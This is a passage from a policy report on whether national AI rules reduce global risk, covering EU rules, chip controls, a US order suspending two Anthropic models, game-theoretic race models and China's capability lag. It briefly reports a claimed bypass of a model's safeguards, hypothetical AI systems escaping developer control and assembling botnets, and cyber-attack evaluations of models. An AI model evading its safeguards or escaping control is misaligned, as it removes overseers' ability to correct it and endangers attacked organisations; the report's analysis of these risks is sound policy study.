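- Customers and companies mostly stay in the market when the rules raise costs or lower quality.
- Keeping two versions costs more than selling the compliant one everywhere.

For frontier models, the last condition is probably the most important. If a rule affects how a company trains a model, keeping a separate version for the rest of the world could require a second, extremely expensive training run. A company can add a label or an output filter for European users alone at little cost. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected only a weak effect from the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. They thought requirements for risk management, record-keeping, robustness and cybersecurity were more likely to spread. They also thought companies might apply European rules to their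 general-purpose models everywhere if compliance required fundamental changes to the models.

Several of the safety duties now in the Act seem well suited to spreading beyond Europe. When a company secures its model weights against theft, it does so for all its customers, since they all use the same weights. Once it has tested a model for dangerous abilities to comply with the Act, it also has the results when it sells the model in Brazil.

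Other governments may also copy European law. Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely to do this than the US federal government, because China had modeled some of its own laws on European ones, including those on data protection and chemicals. They expected any such Chinese law to cover private companies but not the state's own uses of AI. In the United States, they thought European law was more likely to influence individual states, especially California, than the federal government.

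The study makes a forecast that is difficult to check. Like the AI Act, California's law uses a computing threshold and requires incident reports, but two legislatures worried about the same technology might well arrive at similar rules separately. Siegmann and Anderljung themselves warned that imitation is hard to distinguish from separate responses to the same need.

Another limit of market access is that it only influences developers that want the market. A Chinese company that hopes to sell to European banks has a reason to comply with EU rules, but one that earns its money at home can ignore them. Many companies already make separate products for China, so a laxer Chinese version may cost them little. Market access gives regulators the least leverage over models that developers build for their own use or for a government.

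### Chip controls

Export controls affect foreign developers whether or not they want to sell anything. A laboratory that can't buy enough advanced chips can't train as large a model or run as many copies of it. But the controls don't make a laboratory more careful, and they might make it less careful, since safety testing also uses computing power and a laboratory short of chips may prefer to use them for training.

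Analysts disagree about how much the controls have slowed China. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that they have limited the computing power of Chinese companies, but notes that DeepSeek still produced highly competitive open-weight models, helped by more efficient algorithms. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) says the gap between the two countries narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions, and that the controls may have sped this up by pushing China to build cheaper technology of its own.

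A narrowing gap doesn't show that the controls failed, because it might have closed faster without them. Just Security takes what seems a reasonable middle position: the controls still impose costs and delays, especially on chip manufacturing, and may buy time, but they can no longer determine who leads in AI. For a safety regime, time is worth having if someone uses it to make models safer. (Whether Washington should trade chips for Chinese safety commitments is a separate question.)

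### The order that took two models offline

The June 2026 order to Anthropic was a more unusual use of export law. It restricted foreign users of American models but not foreign developers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, without details of the government's concern, and the models were offline within hours.

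*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains the likely legal mechanism. The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations under a 2018 statute. The regulations cover "technology" as well as goods, and can apply to foreign citizens inside the United States. The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new rule. It had already used such letters to block chip sales to China, but this was the first time it had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

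The law is uncertain because it isn't obvious what the export is. Rozenshtein considers three answers:

- The weights are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But customers who use a model over the internet never receive its weights, so a control on weights would affect mainly Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the people who could fix the fault.
- Particular outputs, such as working advice on a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. This would justify a ban on all foreign access only if the model's filters were unreliable.
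- Access to the running model is what the order seems to have covered, and here the law is weakest. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software remotely. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend them to remote access.

An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog raises another doubt. The letter named the two models but no specific outputs, and the department had previously said that potential access alone doesn't count as releasing technology. The underlying issue, according to Tech Policy Press, is that the weights stay on American servers while people abroad can use the model's capabilities. Congress could settle these questions with a statute, and a court might have settled them sooner if Anthropic had sued.

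The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief, said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards in a way that could help make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein notes reports that the partner was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to the company, it had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without the technique.

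If Anthropic was right about that, the order would have achieved little even without Chinese competition, since an attacker could have quickly switched to another American product. Attackers can get around a rule that covers only one company by using its domestic competitors, without turning to foreign models. Anthropic also argued that recalling every model with such a narrow weakness would stop nearly all new releases by any company. If Sacks was right, the case for acting quickly was much stronger, though he would still have to explain why the government reportedly planned no similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities.

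According to MeriTalk, Anthropic agreed to stronger safeguards and closer cooperation. These were fairly modest gains, since a domestic rule could have required both without cutting off foreign customers. The episode was more impressive as a demonstration of government power. As long as a model runs only on its developer's servers, the government of the country where the developer is based can cut off access to it worldwide in an evening.

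### How much danger moves abroad

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the order mainly convinced the world not to rely on American AI. They see three releases as responses to it. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it advertised as free of borders. The city government of Rio de Janeiro soon published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted a model that it said came without "the risk of export controls".

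The advertising surely was, but the models can't have been, at least not entirely, because no one can train a competitive model that quickly. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that the share of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, rose from under 2 percent in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that period came before the June order, and price is another obvious explanation. The figures show that many users will readily switch to a Chinese model, but not that the danger moved with them, since nearly all of those users are presumably doing something harmless.

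Climate economists measure how much of a national policy's benefit is lost abroad. When a country taxes carbon, some of its steel and cement production may move to places without the tax. Economists call this leakage, and they calculate its rate by dividing the increase in emissions abroad by the cut at home. At a rate of 25 percent, a quarter of the benefit is lost, and above 100 percent the tax raises total emissions. Estimates for carbon pricing vary with the industry and the method, but most are well below 100 percent, so climate rules usually do some good even when other countries don't join.

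In the calculation above, if American rules cut the risk at home by 8 points and the Chinese risk rises by 4, the leakage rate by the same measure is 50 percent. The rules still remove about half the risk they would have removed without leakage. They do net harm only if leakage exceeds a threshold slightly above 100 percent.

The comparison holds best for accidents in laboratories. Frontier training needs data centres, chips, electricity and specialists, which are about as hard to move as a steelworks. When a country burns less oil, the price falls and others burn more. Similarly, if American companies trained less, they might buy fewer chips and leave more for everyone else, unless export controls kept those chips from rivals.

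The comparison with carbon leakage is poor for misuse. Steel is expensive to ship, but a criminal can download a model in an afternoon, so leakage could be close to complete wherever an open model is good enough. Each ton of emissions also does about the same harm wherever it comes from, whereas one reckless AI laboratory can matter more than ten careful ones. And carbon leakage results from commercial competition, while a rival government might expand its AI programme for military reasons. The low leakage rates in climate policy are therefore a reason to doubt that AI leakage must be total, but they cannot be used to estimate its size.

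### What stays out of reach

National rules have the least effect on models that anyone can run and on models that no outsider ever sees.

A country can try to keep foreign open-weight models off its own territory. Lawfare reports that the options under debate in Washington include making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and that Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Liability rules or sanctions could keep law-abiding American businesses from using Chinese models, and might be worth having for other reasons, such as protecting those businesses' data, but they wouldn't do much to stop criminals in other countries from using the models.

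Rules for American open-weight models would help with future releases, and Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks if the government applies them at the right points. But a government has to act before a model is published, and in the United States even this is legally difficult. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

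A country has even less control over how a foreign state uses AI internally. If the Chinese military trains a model on its own computers and uses it for its own purposes, a foreign regulator has no sale to forbid and no customer to protect. Chip controls may make the model smaller or delay it. Apart from that, another government can only watch, deter or negotiate. The same limits apply to Chinese officials worried about what the Pentagon is doing.

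### Defence and resilience

Defensive measures can still help with both problems. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, argues that the American debate focuses too much on denying chips to rivals and too little on the points where AI systems connect to the rest of the world, such as cloud services, identity checks, monitoring and security controls. These are mostly under domestic control, which makes them attractive to a country acting alone.

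The clearinghouse for software flaws in Trump's June order is a good example, but it also shows the difficulty. Just Security emphasizes that participation is voluntary for both AI companies and infrastructure operators. Better AI can find flaws faster, but a small hospital with one overworked technician may take weeks to install the fixes. During those weeks the hospital may be at greater risk than before, because attackers can study a patch to learn what it repairs. A country that wants the benefit of finding more flaws also has to pay for technicians, newer equipment and technical support for when an update breaks something like an X-ray machine.

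Governments don't always want to share the flaws they find, either. A state that spies on its rivals has a reason to keep some of them secret and use them. That weakens the best-shot logic, since the country best able to protect everyone may also have the most to gain from leaving others exposed.

Resilience means limiting the damage after a defence has failed. For a hospital, this could be an offline copy of its records and a way of treating patients without computers for a few days. For a bank, it could be the ability to isolate one system without closing all its branches. The attack on Hugging Face ended because the company was watching its own network. It had no say in how OpenAI tested its models, and OpenAI had not yet realized that anything was wrong. Hugging Face's success is encouraging, but most targets don't have a technology company's expertise.

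Biological dangers are harder to handle from inside one country. On its own, a government can stockpile protective equipment, watch for new diseases and prepare to make vaccines quickly, but it can't secure laboratories abroad. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, gives physical security at biological laboratories as an example of what countries will have to adopt globally, because someone can misuse a model built in San Francisco or Shenzhen to cause a catastrophe anywhere.

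Defence helps least against a powerful AI system that has escaped its developer's control in another country. Well-secured networks would make it harder for the system to assemble the kind of botnet Amodei described, and might give people time to shut it down. This could be enough to stop something like the July agents, which a single company stopped. But a country facing a system much better at hacking than any defender would probably need defensive AI that is about as strong, and would have to trust that AI not to fail in the same way.

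## What restraint costs a country in a race

The calculations so far took China's response as given, with the Chinese risk either staying the same or doubling. But each government chooses its response partly by guessing what the other will do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, helps show when unilateral restraint (limiting one's own AI development without a matching promise from the rival) does a country more good than harm and when it only gives the rival an advantage.

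### A game between two countries

Suppose two equally capable countries each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race toward much more powerful AI or to restrain themselves. The winner gains wealth and power worth 100. A country that races alone takes all of it. If both race or both restrain, each can expect half.

The chance of a catastrophe is zero if both countries restrain themselves, 10 percent if one races and 15 percent if both do. A catastrophe destroys the prize, and *L* is the value of everything else each country would lose.

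These numbers are invented, but the structure follows Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a model of agreements between rival powers to pause frontier AI. Leaving out the costs of development and inspection, each country can expect the following:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 50 | −0.1*L* |
| Race | 90 − 0.1*L* | 42.5 − 0.15*L* |

The 90 comes from a 90 percent chance of surviving to collect 100, and the 42.5 from an 85 percent chance of collecting 50.

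If the rival restrains itself, restraint is better when *L* is above 400, because 50 is then more than 90 − 0.1*L*. If the rival races, restraint is better when *L* is above 850, because −0.1*L* is then more than 42.5 − 0.15*L*.

When *L* is below 400, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country gains by racing although both would do better if both held back. With *L* at 200, two racing countries get 12.5 each, while they would get 50 each if both held back. But either could then raise its 50 to 70 by racing alone. Trust doesn't help, because a country that is sure its rival will hold back still gains by racing.

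When *L* is between 400 and 850, each country wants to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a trust dilemma. With *L* at 600, breaking away from mutual restraint lowers a country's payoff from 50 to 30, so it has no reason to cheat. But if its rival is racing, a country gets −60 by holding back and −47.5 by racing, so it races too. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and the countries could get stuck racing even though both would do better under restraint.

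When *L* is above 850, restraint is the best choice even against a rival that races. If *L* is 1,000, a country that holds back alone has an expected payoff of −100, compared with −107.5 if it joins the race.

The upper threshold depends on how much danger a country adds by joining a race that is already under way. In this example, joining adds 5 percentage points, which puts the threshold at 850. If the two risks were independent, as in the earlier example of 10 percent each and 19 percent together, joining would add 9 points and the threshold would fall to 450. If joining added only 2 points, the threshold would rise to 2,200.

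### Beliefs about the danger

In the middle range, a country's choice depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to restrain itself. The required confidence falls quickly as *L* rises:

| *L* | Lowest chance of the rival's restraint that makes restraint worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 450 | 80% |
| 500 | 64% |
| 600 | 38% |
| 800 | 6% |

A government that takes the danger very seriously can therefore restrain itself with little trust in its rival. One that thinks catastrophe less likely may race however much it trusts the other side. Suppose a government puts *L* at 600 but thinks the chances of catastrophe are half as large, 5 percent with one racer and 7.5 percent with two. Its thresholds rise to 900 and 1,850, which leaves *L* below the lower threshold and the government in a prisoner's dilemma, so it will race. A rival that knows this will race too, unless its own fear of catastrophe puts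 it above its upper threshold. Convincing a rival that the danger is real may thus matter as much as convincing it of one's good intentions.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches much the same result with a more detailed model. Two states choose between pausing and racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything of economic value. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. At first, the states are forced to race. As they come to see losing control of the AI as more harmful, each will pause if it trusts the other to do the same, and eventually both pause out of self-interest.

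They argue that this perceived cost is rising. Their evidence includes a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. (The poll came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban and with which two of the paper's authors are affiliated.) But the model depends on both governments seeing the danger, and an American poll is no evidence of Beijing's views and little evidence of what the White House would give up.

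Other models produce a prisoner's dilemma by assuming that governments care mostly about their rank. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula leaves out catastrophe, so a country that pauses alone is bound to lose. The paper justifies this formula by arguing that domination by a rival is an immediate risk, while misalignment lies in the future. Some governments may think this way, but that doesn't establish that racing is good for their countries.

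Gan's main example also assumes a prisoner's dilemma. It sets the value of strategic control at four times that of everything else a government would lose in a catastrophe, which is like setting *L* at 25 in the game above. Gan says these values are not based on evidence.

### When each side can react

The simple game lasts one round, but a real race lasts years, and each side can respond to the other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two competing firms and suggest their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can speed up or slow down at any time, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research.

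When the risk is low, the firms always race. When the risk is intermediate, racing and pacing are both stable. When the risk is high, unconditional racing is no longer stable, because a firm gains by pausing for a while even if its rival never slows down. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm gives up less growth by staying within safe limits.

The ability to react also offers a way out of the prisoner's dilemma. If two firms are level and can see each other's progress immediately, they can keep pacing as long as each would rather both pace than both race. Each knows that if it speeds up, the other will too, and both will end up worse off.

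Secrecy weakens the threat that a rival will respond to cheating by racing too. Suppose doing safety research slows a firm's AI development to half its top speed, and a firm that cheats can hide its progress for six months. By the time its rival notices, the cheating firm has a lead worth three months of full-speed work, and it keeps that lead even if the rival starts racing. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the more tempting it is to cheat.

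Detecting a rival's restraint faster can sometimes make restraint harder. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can't start again once they stop, and neither is sure that its rival is rational enough ever to stop. With too little trust, both race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, both could stop at once, but faster detection may at first make this harder, because a firm that will quickly find out when its rival stops is tempted to let the rival go first. Once detection is fast enough, stopping early becomes stable again. The result depends on stopping being permanent, which is truer of dismantling a programme than of pausing a training run.

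### How much safety racers give up

Countries also choose how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides the standard model of this choice. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

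Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. The larger *μ* is, the more skill decides the race. When it is small, a team can win by cutting corners.

Suppose none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety *s* by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*μ*. With enmity *e*, winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. In this no-information case, doubling the enmity has the same effect as doubling the number of teams.

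The paper also gives formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* set at 2, they produce these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

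Knowing how strong the teams are generally makes a race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety to stay ahead. But where enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' strengths than to know only its own.

The evidence does not settle whether rivals should hide their capabilities from each other. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that public information about capabilities is less risky than private information. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close cut safety drastically. The overall effect depends on which of these responses matters more. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy makes it harder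 to build the trust an agreement needs.

### Rivals that are not equal

The United States and China aren't level in AI, and a gap changes both sides' incentives. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a leader and a laggard who gradually learn more about a dangerous technology. At any point, each can deploy what it has or wait until it understands the technology better. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster that hurts both.

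If the two countries are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is very weak, the laggard waits unless it catches up. A hostile laggard that isn't far behind will cut corners, because that gives it a real chance of winning. The shared danger then falls if the laggard draws level. The paper compares this to the end of a running race, where a runner who is far behind gives up but one who is slightly behind may be tempted to take a short cut.

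If the model is right, chip controls that keep a hostile rival just behind the leader could make the rival more reckless than it would be if it caught up or had no hope of catching up.

Some experimental evidence points the same way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they also responded to what their opponent had just done. This is weak evidence about states, because people in an experiment risk much less than a government does and have no advisers or generals. But it suggests the behaviour isn't just a product of the models' assumptions.

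Mutual restraint would keep a laggard behind, which gives it another reason to resist. If the leader in the two-country game can expect 80 percent of the prize and the laggard 20 percent, whether both race or both restrain, the leader now prefers matched restraint once *L* is above 100, but the laggard prefers it only above 700. Karpf's complaint that a slowdown suits the leading company also applies to countries.

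### Whether winning is worth it

The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and still argue against racing. They add that the advantage would be decisive only if AI caused a sudden leap in military power and undermined nuclear deterrence. If progress were gradual, other states could keep up or interfere.

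On these assumptions, they argue, a racing country has to get past three dangers. Its rival may attack its data centres before it finishes building its AI system, since waiting would mean permanent defeat for the rival. If the country finishes, it may lose control of a system strong enough to defeat a great power's army. If it keeps control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower the country's democratic institutions.

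Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, two cooperating countries get a payoff of 10 each and two racing countries get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. (Their table seems to swap the last two numbers, but the text makes the meaning clear.) With these payoffs, a country should cooperate if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will cooperate too.

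One of their own examples shows how the conclusion could fail. In it, the United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it will build the system. Their answer, that an agreement could reduce the 20 percent, is reasonable, but the decision still depends heavily on whether a government sees defeat as equal to extinction or merely as very bad.

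The argument works best against people who want a crash programme to build superintelligence and dominate the world with it, and less well against those who expect both the advantage from AI and the risks of pursuing it to be smaller. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) partly addresses this weakness by arguing that people may overestimate what the winner gains and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

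### Whether safety costs speed

Most of these models assume that a safer developer is a slower one. Armstrong and colleagues, for example, subtract safety directly from a team's score. A pause obviously does slow a developer down, but it is much less obvious that other safety measures do.

A frontier AI company divides its computing power among research on stronger models, safety research and serving customers. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that companies racing at full speed put 50 percent into stronger models, 5 percent into safety and the rest into serving customers. On those figures, a company could double its safety research by moving 5 percent of its computing power from serving customers to safety. It would lose revenue but wouldn't have to slow its research on stronger models, at least until the lost revenue limited how many chips it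 could buy.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), China has introduced the world's most extensive and detailed AI rules over the past four years without dramatically slowing innovation. The rules may still have slowed it somewhat, since nobody can observe how fast Chinese AI would have advanced without them. But China's experience is evidence against the claim that any serious regulation means losing the race.

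Safety work can also make a disaster more likely, because people take more risks when a technology seems safer. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, neither side deploys the most powerful version it can build if that version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. Below about 17 percent, both deploy it immediately. Cutting the risk from 21 to 16 percent therefore raises the overall chance of a disaster. The effect goes away once the technology is safe enough.

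In Gan's model of competing laboratories, faster racing cancels only part of the benefit of better safety research. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive and the laboratories keep the same speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 63 percent. But the laboratories respond by racing faster, so it falls only to 66 percent. Safety research is still well worth doing in this model.

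### Whether the first to arrive takes everything

In the two-country game, a country that restrains itself alone gets none of the prize. If it instead kept 30 and the winner got 70, matching a rival's restraint would be the better choice when *L* is above 130, down from 400. Restraint against a racing rival would be better when *L* is above 310, down from 850.

The more elaborate models give similar results. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are usually more dangerous when a small performance advantage greatly improves the chance of winning. Gan compares laboratories during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When arriving early matters half as much for winning the commercial prize, the period lengthens from 18 months to 29, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent.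 These figures are calculated for a scenario from the AI Futures Project and are not estimates of the real risk.

A temporary lead may not decide the outcome. In one version of Gan's model of a pause, the follower cheats and overtakes a leader that stays paused for three years. When the leader resumes, it still reaches the final milestone first because it does research much faster. The follower's lead matters only if the follower can use it to do something irreversible before the leader catches up.

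The defensive measures a country can take alone therefore have another use. Patched networks and well-protected nuclear forces reduce both what a rival could gain by winning the race and what the country would lose by holding back.

### Whether a country acts as one player

Treating the United States as a single player hides the competition among its companies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also uses a two-player model, but notes that the real race may involve private companies and smaller states.

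In Gan's model, three laboratories race through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a rule that set a common pace to maximize their joint profit, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6 percent. Each laboratory races because it gets all the benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger it adds. One laboratory that slows down alone achieves far less than a rule for all three. The White House accord of September 2026 wouldn't slow the race in the model, because it lets each company choose how much computing power to put into research.

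The two-country game assumes that a government can choose restraint. A government that can't make its own companies slow down doesn't have that option, whatever it promises abroad. Some kind of national regime therefore has to exist before an agreement with China can work, even if national rules achieve little by themselves.

### Spending a lead

A country that is ahead can use part of its lead for safety. If the leader is six months ahead and the rival keeps working at full speed, the leader can stop for six months before the rival draws level, or work at half speed for a year. Either way it gains six months for testing and safety research. A cautious government would use less of the lead, perhaps four months, in case it had overestimated the gap.

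A rival that is six months behind and depends on copying the leader, as Chinese laboratories may, will take longer than six months to catch up if the leader stops. Gan models a follower that advances through its own research and also closes a fixed share of the gap each month by learning from the leader. In this model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up once the leader stops.

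But the 12-month figure is a judgement that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. Working backward from it in the model implies that about 80 percent of the follower's progress must come from the leader. If the follower learned nothing from the leader, a six-month lead would give the leader only six months.

A leader can slow down and still stay ahead indefinitely, provided it moves at least as fast as the rival could on its own. But its margin shrinks, which leaves it less time to react if the rival speeds up.

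Gan finds that a pause by the leader alone is surprisingly effective. If both countries race at full speed, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 percent. A 12-month pause by the leader, with safety research continuing, cuts this to 29 percent, compared with 27 percent for a joint pause of the same length.

These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere when the first country reaches the final milestone, perhaps because its AI can then defend against the other's. Dropping that assumption raises the risk from 7 to 79 percent for a joint 24-month pause. The good result for a pause by one side is therefore weak evidence for anyone who doubts that the winner could make its rival's AI safe.

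The timing of the leader's slowdown also matters. In the same model, a monthly ceiling on risk makes the leader's own AI safer but raises global risk. The ceiling mostly slows the leader late in the takeoff period, which can let a less careful follower catch up when AI is most dangerous.

Even when restraint leaves a country worse off, the loss may be small. Fudenberg and Koh give an example of a firm with a small lead whose rival will never slow down. The leader slows down until the rival catches up, then races again. It ends up only about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced the whole time. A firm that cares only about profit would still choose to race, but a government that cared about the people a disaster would harm might accept the loss.

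Using up a lead could also make an agreement easier to reach. With the prize split 80 to 20, the laggard in the two-country game wants matched restraint only when *L* is above 700. Once the two countries are level, both want it when *L* is above 400. But level rivals have less time to respond to cheating. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

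## How far China stands outside: its models, its rules and its safety work

The argument that domestic rules achieve little assumes that China has, or will soon have, models capable of serious harm, and that its developers do not face comparable rules. In late 2026 Chinese models were about half a year behind American ones, close enough to be dangerous in many of the same ways. But China regulates public AI services more heavily than the US federal government does, although most of its rules concern what a chatbot may say and few concern catastrophic risks.

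### How far behind the models are

Testers usually measure how far Chinese models trail American ones by finding the American model that a new Chinese model matches and counting the months between their releases. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into one index, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

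CAISI, the US government's testing unit, uses a statistical method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the chance of success is 1/(1 + *e*^−(*θ*−*δ*)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, the model performed at the level of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only about two months.

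The estimates differ largely because the tests do. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, and included some that are not public, so that developers could not easily have prepared for them. V4 did well on the familiar public tests and much worse on the others:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (public) | 97% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 90% | 96% |
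| Fixing faults in real software (public) | 74% | 81% |
| Abstract puzzles (semi-private) | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private) | 44% | 78% |

Easy tests also hide differences in ability. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4, so its odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. But if V4 solves a task 97 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 can do less than 3 percentage points better.

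This helps to explain why gaps expressed as percentages look so small. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent in April (Caixin Global, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 percent. All three figures are compatible with a lag of several months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) itself notes growing doubts about how reliable such benchmarks are.

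The lag probably shrank in the first half of 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched an American model from December in overall ability and one from February in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* similarly found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks. The institute had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025.

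The difference in performance between short and long tasks may matter as much as average performance. An attack on a whole network requires a model to keep to a plan over many steps, and Chinese models seem weaker at this. Huxiu's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, drew the same conclusion from users' experience and expected Chinese models to need another one or two years to catch up on long, complex programming jobs.

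Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, looked closer to the frontier at first. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). An Associated Press story on BNN Bloomberg, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), reported that K3 ranked third in the world that month.

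The British and American testers were less impressed with Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models had to build attacks using 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best models were able to run code of their choice in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5.

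K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the testers had given the model a way in. Even so, someone with a copy of K3 could probably use it to attack a small, badly protected organisation with little further help, so China already has the models needed for that kind of harm.

The most recent estimates point to a slightly wider gap. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October, Barry based the estimate on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had announced in August. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months as export controls and an American crackdown on distillation took effect. About six months is a reasonable central estimate, with a plausible range of four to nine.

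Any such estimate of the gap depends partly on when it is made. The gap is smallest when a strong Chinese model comes out, and then grows by a month every month until the next one. The estimate also covers only models that outsiders can test, and nobody outside China knows what its laboratories are holding back. If AI is advancing faster than before, as Amodei says, a six-month lag means a larger difference in ability than it did in 2024.

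### Few chips, many open models

Chinese developers have much less computing power than their American rivals. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). DeepSeek admitted it could not offer V4 Pro to most customers because it lacked the chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank. US officials say that DeepSeek trained the model on smuggled Nvidia chips. In its technical report, the company does not say which chips it used.

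China's supply of advanced chips was not improving quickly in mid-2026. Egypt Independent reported in June that Trump had approved exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, but Beijing had not yet cleared companies to import it. Beijing needs advanced chips soon but also wants Chinese companies to buy from Chinese chipmakers, which can't make enough.

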